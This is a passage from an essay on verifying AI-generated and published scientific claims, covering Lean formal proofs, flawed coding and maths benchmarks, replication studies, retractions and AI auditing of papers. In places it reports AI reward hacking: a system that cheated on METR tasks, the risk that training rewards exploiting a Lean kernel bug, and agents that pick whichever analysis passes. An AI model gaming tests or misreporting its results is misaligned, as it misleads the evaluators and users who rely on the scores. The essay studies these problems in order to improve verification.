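Formal proof comes closest to the ideal of checking the claim and not the claimant. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees studied the proof for four years and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales wanted certainty, so he started a project to have a computer check every step, and finished it in 2014.

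A formal proof, as Hales (2026) defines it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People generally leave this to a proof assistant because there are too many steps. In Lean, the process works roughly like this:

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language.
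2. A large program called the elaborator translates them into a much simpler language and fills in details that the author left out.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the translated proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.
4. Lean lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the theorem depends. Users need this list because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and records the gap as an extra axiom.

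The author may be a language model that invents things, but an invalid step still has to get past the kernel.

Lean's kernel cannot establish that the theorem is the one people had in mind. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by exactly 2. Suppose the Lean version only requires infinitely many pairs of primes *p* and *q* that differ by *at most* 2. Then *p* and *q* can be the same prime, and the theorem follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, although it has no bearing on the twin prime conjecture.

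Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any such proof in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians had to ask them eight days later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that his attempts to get one from Claude had run to over 250,000 pages.

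The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result. Mathlib is the shared mathematics library that Lean users maintain.

| Buzzard's question | What could go wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It may differ subtly from the real problem | They used a statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
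| Does the code compile? | A step may fail | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The author may have changed a definition or proved something weaker | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | The kernel may have a bug | Several separately written kernels accepted the proof |

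Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and training that rewards an AI system for proofs that compile would also reward it for exploiting such a bug. Checking a proof with separately written kernels helps because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the check.

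Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his checks with Claude Code and published a log of them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude Code uses the same family of models that helped to find the proof. This would be a concern if his log were the only evidence, but many other people compiled the code and ran their own checkers.

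Mathematicians therefore reached greater confidence in a day than the Kepler referees reached in four years, without needing to know whether Claude is honest. But the Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because experts had written and vetted its formal statement before anyone had a proof. A result about newer or more obscure objects may need new definitions, and if the AI system that writes the proof also writes the definitions, somebody has to read them carefully.

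### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only some of the claims came with formal proofs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough.

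Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative told the news site Retraction Watch that about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

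Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Buzzard notes in Xena that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

Readers also had to be careful with manuscripts that came with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code did not even state the manuscript's main theorem. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), he gives the example of manuscript 194, which is presented as a proof of a conjecture in algebra that Christer Lech posed in 1960, but whose Lean code proves only a corollary. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed more than this, and suspects that it published while some formalisations were incomplete. By mid-November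 nobody had systematically checked the whole release against his four questions.

Mathematicians have confirmed at least one major result by reading its proof. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood cases, a certain function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. One of OpenAI's results excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. Number theorists had worked through this proof by 19 October, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Alpöge's later proof of the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker result, confirmed it by a separate route. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person had edited the write-up, which may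 have helped the readers.

Other results had formal proofs but no readers who understood them. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well computers can approximate solutions to many hard problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. A journal editor who screened papers for clarity would probably have rejected the manuscript, even though it came with Lean code.

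Most of the release is still unsettled. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof.

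### When the proof and the paper differ

A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The flawed proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem was true, but a user who saw only that the code compiled might have thought the original argument was sound.

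OpenAI's best-known result before the October release was a September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches there. One estimate in the written paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and it is proved by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

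The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate in her own work would be relying on something the machine never checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such written proofs need the same peer review as any others.

Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found the solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. A formal check of those proofs would have found nothing wrong, because the false claim was that the solutions were new.

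### When the test is wrong

Software is the next best case, because anyone who has a program can run it. But a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and the result it requires may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which is then run against hidden tests to see whether it works. The name includes "Verified" because OpenAI paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024.

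In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function, so a programmer who did exactly what the description asked would have failed.

The 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole set, enough to distort comparisons between the best models. An audit of failures is good at finding tests that reject correct programs, but it is unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones, because a wrong program that passes is counted as a success.

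Mathematical benchmarks have similar trouble. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of problems hard enough to occupy specialists for days, each with a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. In June 2026 Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for a correct answer, which is a practical case of von Neumann's problem of the faulty checker.

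### When the source aims at the test

Flawed tests do more damage when the source can exploit them. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the system passed some tasks by cheating. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

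A source's character can matter even when its claims are checked, because some checks are incomplete. If a source gives two factors of a number, multiplying them shows whether they are right. A coding test examines only part of what people want, so a program can pass without doing the job. An honest but unskilled programmer will seldom write such a program by accident, whereas a system that has learned to maximise its score may do so regularly. The same pass rate may therefore be weaker evidence of working code when it comes from the system than when it comes from the programmer.

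Testers can respond by keeping the tests secret, replacing them often, or inspecting how the system got its result. These measures help, but inspecting the system means examining the source, which this position was meant to avoid. The problem is much smaller for formal proof, because the four questions cover most of the ways to pass without a real proof.

### Laboratory experiments

An experiment has no answer key for the source to find, but it is slow and supports only the claim it tested. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues reported a good example in *Nature* in 2026. They asked Robin, a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and analyses data, for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away waste more effectively. It also suggested drugs that might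 do this and an experiment to test them.

People did the laboratory work, treating cultured retinal cells with the drugs and measuring how much material the cells took up. A compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased the uptake. Robin analysed the results and suggested further candidates, including ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the uptake too. A further experiment that Robin proposed pointed to greater activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells remove fats, as a possible mechanism.

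The researchers could test Robin's idea without trusting its reading of the literature, because the cells would have taken up no more material if the idea had been wrong. However, Robin also analysed the measurements, so it helped judge its own proposal. Another team can remove that weakness by reanalysing the raw data or, better, by repeating the experiment.

The experiment confirmed an effect on cells in a dish. Only a trial in patients can show whether ripasudil preserves sight, and roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. The experiment also could not test the claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. The reliability of that claim depends on how well Robin and its makers had searched.

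### Claims without a quick test

Some claims can't be checked in time. If an AI source predicts that the number of people with Parkinson's will double by 2050, the prediction will be easy to check, but not for 24 years. Probabilities are harder to check, because a source can be right to call an event 70% likely even if the event doesn't happen. If the events that a source rates at 70% really happen 60% of the time, it would take about a hundred such forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish the shortfall clearly from chance. Weather forecasters collect that many in months, but a source that predicts wars or pandemics will be replaced by its developer long before it has that many.

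In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr suggested looking for contradictions as a partial remedy. If a source gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and we can tell without waiting for either date. But forecasts that don't contradict each other can still all be wrong.

There is no decisive test of a historical cause, because nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo to see whether war breaks out anyway. If an AI source quotes a telegram, a historian can expose an invented one by checking whether it exists, who sent it and when it arrived. But two sources can agree about every telegram and still disagree about what would have happened without the assassination.

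Reports that combine evidence with value judgements are harder still to check. Suppose a health service asks an AI agent whether to pay for the blood-pressure drug as a treatment for Parkinson's. Every number in the agent's report might be correct, but its recommendation also depends on which studies it left out and how it weighed slower decline against more falls from low blood pressure. A reader could find the missing studies only by repeating much of the search. No experiment can determine how many falls are worth an extra year of steady walking. The health service can require the agent to state that weighting separately from the evidence, so that doctors and patients who disagree can substitute their own and see whether the recommendation changes.

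## Whether science corrects itself after publication

When a claim can't be tested quickly, readers depend on somebody finding any mistake later. Defenders of science also rely on later correction. They accept that reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts, but they see publication as the start of a claim's examination. Over the following years, they argue, other researchers repeat the study or try to build on it, and the community abandons claims that fail. Researchers have since tested this defence by repeating hundreds of published studies and tracking what happened to papers that turned out to be wrong.

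### How many positive findings should be true

How much there is to correct depends on how many published findings are false. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. It uses three quantities:

- The prior odds, *R*, are the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that researchers in a field test.
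- The power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists.
- The significance threshold, α, is the chance that a study reports an effect when there is none. Most fields set it at 0.05.

If nothing else goes wrong, the share of positive findings that are true is

(1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 drugs against Parkinson's disease, and 100 of them work. If their studies have a power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the 100 drugs that work. They also get false positives for 5% of the 1,000 that don't, or 50 drugs. So 80 of the 130 positive findings, or 62%, are true. If the studies are small and their power is only 0.2, they detect 20 working drugs and still produce 50 false positives. The share of positive findings that are true falls to 29%.

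Ioannidis also allowed for bias, which he defined as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance because they left out certain patients or changed the outcome they measured. If this happens in one analysis in ten, the 62% becomes 36% and the 29% becomes 16%. An AI agent that tries forty definitions of disease progression and reports the one that works is an extreme case. If the forty tests were independent, a useless drug would pass at least one of them 87% of the time. A positive result would then raise the chance that the drug works from 9% to about 10%. Real definitions overlap, so the false positive rate would be lower, but a reader who sees one analysis cannot tell how many the agent ran.

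Whether the formula shows that most findings are false depends on how often researchers test unlikely hypotheses, run small studies or bias their analyses, all of which Ioannidis had to estimate. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the proof partly circular because his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that no study can count for more than a little. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the findings in his examples had anywhere from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. He thought the chance was probably below 50% for most research other than large studies and randomised trials, even without bias.

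The same arithmetic explains why defenders value replication so much. If researchers repeat all 130 positive studies with a power of 0.8, about 64 of the true findings and two or three of the false ones will come out positive again, so 96% of the findings that replicate are true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends the calculation to several teams. If ten teams test one drug at the same odds and power, and we learn only that at least one found an effect, the chance that the drug works is about 20%. If we learn that at least three did, the chance is 90%. These figures hold only if no team is biased and the ten do not share a flaw, such as the missing frail patients.

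### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals. A third project repeated 21 social science experiments from the two most prestigious general journals, and eight failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

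Two projects covered laboratory biology. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Mathur and colleagues repeated experiments from influential cancer papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a coalition of more than 50 laboratories, reported in 2025 on experiments that used three common methods.

The widest project is SCORE, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

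| Project | Sample | Significant effect in the original direction | Effect size compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 studies | 36% | 49% |
| Experimental economics | 18 studies | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 studies | 62% | about 50% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | 43% | 15% |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 47 experiments | 15–45%, across five criteria | about 60% |
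| SCORE | 164 papers | 49% | about 42% |

These rates are far below what we would expect if the original results were right. The economics replications were large enough that about 92% should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured. Replications normally find somewhat smaller effects, because journals prefer positive results and a study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to come out positive. But this explains only part of the gap. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) estimates that even the true findings had effects only 71% as large as first reported, and attributes the rest of the gap to false positives.

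The projects could cover only work that could be repeated. The cancer team planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan the replications were public for four of the 193.

SCORE met the same obstacle when its researchers tried the easier task of rerunning the original analyses. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) states that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tested 143 papers and got approximately the published result for 74% and exactly that result for 54%. The approximate rate was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. AI agents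 could do well on this measure, since an operator can easily publish their code.

For each of another 100 papers, SCORE gave at least five analysts the original data and question and let them choose their own methods. About three-quarters of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% supported the opposite conclusion. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect size close to the original.

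### Why the rate depends on the definition of success

Suppose the first study of the blood-pressure drug finds that it slows Parkinson's by 25%, with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, from 10% to 40%. A larger study finds a slowing of 8%, with an interval from 2% to 14%. Both studies find that the drug helps, but the second finds a third of the benefit. Whether it counts as a successful replication depends on the criterion:

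| Criterion | Verdict on the drug | Psychology | Economics | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Success | 36% | 61% | 43% | 49% |
| The original estimate lies inside the new study's interval | Failure | 47% | 67% | 18% | 29% |
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Success | 68% | 78% | 62% | 75% |

The criterion in the top row ignores the size of the effect, so the drug passes although its benefit has shrunk by two-thirds. The interval test favors small, imprecise replications because their wide intervals easily include the original estimate, while the narrow interval of a large, precise replication may exclude it. Combining the studies gives the highest rates because it counts the original result as evidence, even though that result was sampled only because it was positive.

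Other criteria for a successful replication widen the range further. In the cancer project, 79% of the positive effects went in the same direction as the original, though chance alone would give 50%. Only 3% were at least as large as the original. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to SCORE and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

None of these rates is the share of published findings that are true. A real effect can fail to appear in a replication, and a false one will reach significance in the right direction about 2.5% of the time. If *q* is the share of findings that are true, the expected success rate is roughly

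*q* × power + (1 − *q*) × 0.025.

With a power of 95%, SCORE's rate of 49% would mean that about half of the findings were true. But the power calculation assumes that the original studies measured their effects correctly, and most overestimated them. If the real power was 65%, about three-quarters of the findings could be true. Neither estimate accounts for effects that exist in one setting but not in another. Some probably did vary in this way, since nearly 10% of the SCORE papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction, much more than chance would produce.

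So the projects did not establish that half of all findings are false. Still, a reader of a single positive paper in these fields has good reason to doubt that the effect exists, and even more reason to doubt that it is as large as reported.

### How far a correction travels

The strongest correction a journal can make is a retraction, which tells readers not to rely on a paper. Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers in 2013 and found that journals took an average of 33 months after publication to retract them. The average was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Much of this difference arises because recent papers had not had time for a long delay, though journals may also have become faster. The averages leave out bad papers that nobody has retracted, and journals rarely retract a paper just because a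 replication failed.

Many researchers cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider collected 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a work after its retraction, and reported in 2021 that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, describe a widely cited safety review of the weedkiller glyphosate that was secretly written by employees of Monsanto, which manufactured glyphosate. Court documents exposed this in 2017, but the review continued to influence papers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles. The journal retracted it in 2025, twenty-five years after publication.

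In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy counted citations of the papers in the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

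Researchers disagree about whether weak papers attract more attention, and the question is still open. In 2023, Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers and found no association between those estimates and citations. But they made the estimates with a machine-learning model, and SCORE found such predictions unreliable.

There is less doubt that a failed replication changes little about how a study is cited. Paul von Hippel followed 98 of the original psychology papers and reported in 2022 that failure reduced a paper's citations by only 5% to 9% compared with papers that replicated, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. A citation is not always an endorsement, but someone who reads an article that omits a failed replication will not learn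 from it that the finding is in doubt.

AI sources can pass on the same errors. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model to assess 217 papers thirty times each. Journals had retracted the papers, or the papers had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The model was weak by current standards and worked without web search. A system whose operator has connected it to a list of retractions could look up each paper's status and easily do better than most human authors.

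### Eighteen years and thirteen days

In March 2006 *Nature* published a study by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. They reported that a particular cluster of the protein amyloid-beta, which they named Aβ*56, impaired memory when they injected it into rats. The result seemed to identify a cause of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, and hundreds of papers soon cited it.

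Some laboratories could not find the protein. Dennis Selkoe, a leading Alzheimer's researcher at Harvard, reported in 2008 that he had failed to find it in human fluids. Such reports had little effect, partly because people can always blame a negative result on technique. In late 2021 Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, noticed signs that somebody had altered images in the paper. *Nature* attached a warning in July 2022, and a week later *Science* published a long investigation. Ashe eventually agreed that the paper contained manipulated images, and every author except Lesné agreed to its retraction. It had nearly 2,500 citations when *Nature* retracted it on 24 June 2024.

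The suspicious images had been in print for more than fifteen years, and any reader could have examined them. Ashe still maintains that Aβ*56 exists, and plenty of other evidence supports the wider theory that amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's. But other laboratories had spent years and public money on a result they might have dropped much earlier.

The *Lancet* had to act much faster in 2020. On 22 May it published an analysis of 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals, which found that those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company. Within three days the World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

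Readers quickly saw that the numbers could not be right. For example, the paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when official counts had 67 for the whole country. On 28 May more than 100 researchers set out their objections in an open letter. The *Lancet* published a warning on 2 June. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, thirteen days after publication.

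The pandemic explains much of this speed. Thousands of doctors urgently wanted the answer, and they could compare the paper with public death counts even though they could not see the patient records. The records behind the AI-written Parkinson's paper would also be hidden, but few people would be checking it. Even the fast correction did not reach everyone. *Science* examined 200 articles that had cited the Surgisphere papers after their retraction and found that more than half did not mention the retraction.

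### Reforms and the record of physics

Still, scientists ran the replication projects and journals published the embarrassing results, which a community that conceals its errors would not have done. But the projects are slow. Tyner and colleagues' results appeared eight to seventeen years after the papers they tested.

Replication failures also led journals to change how they select papers. With a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the planned method before anyone collects data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so authors have little reason to search for a positive one. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

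Researchers might choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, and many of the 71 were replications. Yet only half of the reports that tested new ideas had positive results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a similar pattern in large trials of heart treatments funded by an American government institute. In 2000, researchers began to register each trial's main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before then showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and standards of care had also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

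Registration is easy to impose on AI agents. A journal could require the operator to register the agent's analysis plan before giving the agent access to the hospital records. The agent that tries forty definitions would then have to commit to one. The rule works only if the records are locked until then, because otherwise the agent can run the analysis first and write the plan afterwards.

Defenders can also point out that nearly all the replication projects covered psychology, social science and biomedicine. The mature physical sciences have a much stronger record, and people constantly test their main results by building things that depend on them. Satellite navigation would drift by about ten kilometres a day if engineers ignored the theory of relativity.

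One reason is a stricter threshold. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance would produce such a signal less than once in about three million experiments. By Ioannidis's formula, more than 99.9% of such findings would be true even if only one in a thousand tested hypotheses were true. That calculation leaves out systematic error. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a signal well past the threshold. The cause was a badly connected cable. OPERA had asked other physicists to look for a mistake, and within nine months it had found the fault and a second experiment had measured the normal speed.

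Physics may owe some of its reputation for reliability to the results that have reached the textbooks. In 1987, the statistician Larry Hedges found that published measurements of particle properties disagreed with each other about as often as results in social science did. New measurements in physics can be wrong too, but physicists can usually tell which ones within a few years because, unlike researchers testing a claim about Parkinson's patients, they have precise theories and can measure the same quantity in several ways.

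### The cost of caution

Even when correction works, it can take longer than the evidence requires. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that science, like a court, admits only certain kinds of evidence. Courts exclude rumours about a defendant even when they carry some information. An ideal reasoner who used all the evidence would often reach the truth sooner, and some individuals do. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the planet would warm because of carbon dioxide from human activity, around eighty years before scientists agreed that this warming would happen.

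Cotra defends the slow rules anyway. She says people start from different assumptions and will never settle their differences by argument, so it is useful to have a process that collects enough evidence to convince nearly everyone. It is also easier to check whether scientists followed rules such as replication than whether they have good character. She expects governments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI if they stopped insisting on scientific evidence.

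The delay in the Arrhenius example was less avoidable than it looks. In 1896 nobody could have known which of many bold estimates to believe. In 1900 Knut Ångström published measurements that seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would change little. Showing why he was wrong took better instruments and a better understanding of the upper atmosphere.

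Cotra worries that AI changes too fast for this process. METR found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants left or changed what they worked on to avoid working without AI. The first result was sound, but it described tools that people had stopped using. Many of the findings that Queen and Zou retested had gone out of date in the same way. Cotra nevertheless thinks scientists may agree on the main risks in time, because each new model provides new evidence and AI could speed up the research.

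### Auditing published papers with AI

AI could also shorten the delay by searching existing papers for errors. The earliest large audit used ordinary software. In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck, a program that recalculates reported statistics, on psychology papers from 1985 to 2013. Half of the papers that reported such statistics had at least one inconsistent figure, and one in eight had an error that might have changed a conclusion.

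Software can also check figures. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David searched a toxicology journal by eye for suspicious images and found them in 63 papers. Imagetwin, an AI tool, flagged almost all of these and 41 others he had missed. A similar tool might have flagged images in the Alzheimer's paper years earlier.

Language models can also look for errors of reasoning. The Black Spatula Project is named after a 2024 study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen tools, in which 7,000 times 60 was given as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The error made the estimated exposure look close to the safety limit when it was far below it. In March 2025 *Nature* reported that the project had checked about 500 papers and put its false-positive rate at around 10%. A rival project, YesNoError, had checked 37,000. The researcher Nick Brown examined 40 of the papers YesNoError had flagged and found false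 alarms in 14.

Later that year Federico Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 search machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures. It reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false positives. Most of the mistakes were minor. Models from earlier in 2025 did much worse on errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Guijin Son and colleagues tested them on 83 papers with such errors, and the best model found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one, although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

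Predicting which findings will replicate has proved harder than finding errors, and a paper with no visible errors can still report an effect that does not exist. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters were right about 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, while none of the three automated systems was consistently effective. Andrew Tyner told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive". SCORE began in 2019, and newer models might do better.

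Ioannidis's reasoning also applies to claims that a paper is wrong. Suppose 2% of papers contain an error that overturns their conclusion, and an AI auditor flags 90% of those papers and 10% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 papers, it will flag 180 that are seriously wrong and 980 that are not, so about five in six flagged papers will be sound. Kaurov and Oreskes expect that somebody will soon audit the whole literature, and warn that a company or campaign group could use the results to discredit science in general. Someone could publish the list of 1,160 flagged papers in a few minutes, but specialists would have to read each paper and decide whether the alleged error matters in order to find the 180.

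## Whether checking can keep pace with machine output

The specialists who would have to read the papers an AI auditor flags also review new manuscripts, and AI has added to that work too. The effort of doing research no longer limits how many manuscripts reach them, but a careful review still takes several hours.

### What the effort of writing used to do

Volunteer moderators at the preprint server arXiv check that submissions are suitable but do not review them in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators could simply restrict the few people who far exceeded it.

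Editors could also infer something about the author from the effort behind a paper. An author who had spent a year studying the blood-pressure drug probably believed the result, and cranks seldom produced forty orderly pages with a full set of analyses. Economists call such effort a costly signal, which works as long as weak authors find it harder to send than strong ones do.

In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), researchers know how good their work is, but a journal editor sees only how ambitious it looks. As papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, so the editor has to demand more ambitious papers to tell them apart, and these take reviewers longer to check. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers then see less value in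 reviewing and volunteer less of their time. This harm would not occur if the editor could observe quality directly, so it comes more from the loss of information than from the number of papers. The paper does not estimate how close any real journal is to the point where verified knowledge stops growing.

There is some evidence that good prose no longer indicates good research. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI gives articles a sheen, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

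### How more submissions can mean worse publications

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are sound. Its reviewers pass 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. They accept 160 of each, so half of what the journal publishes is sound.

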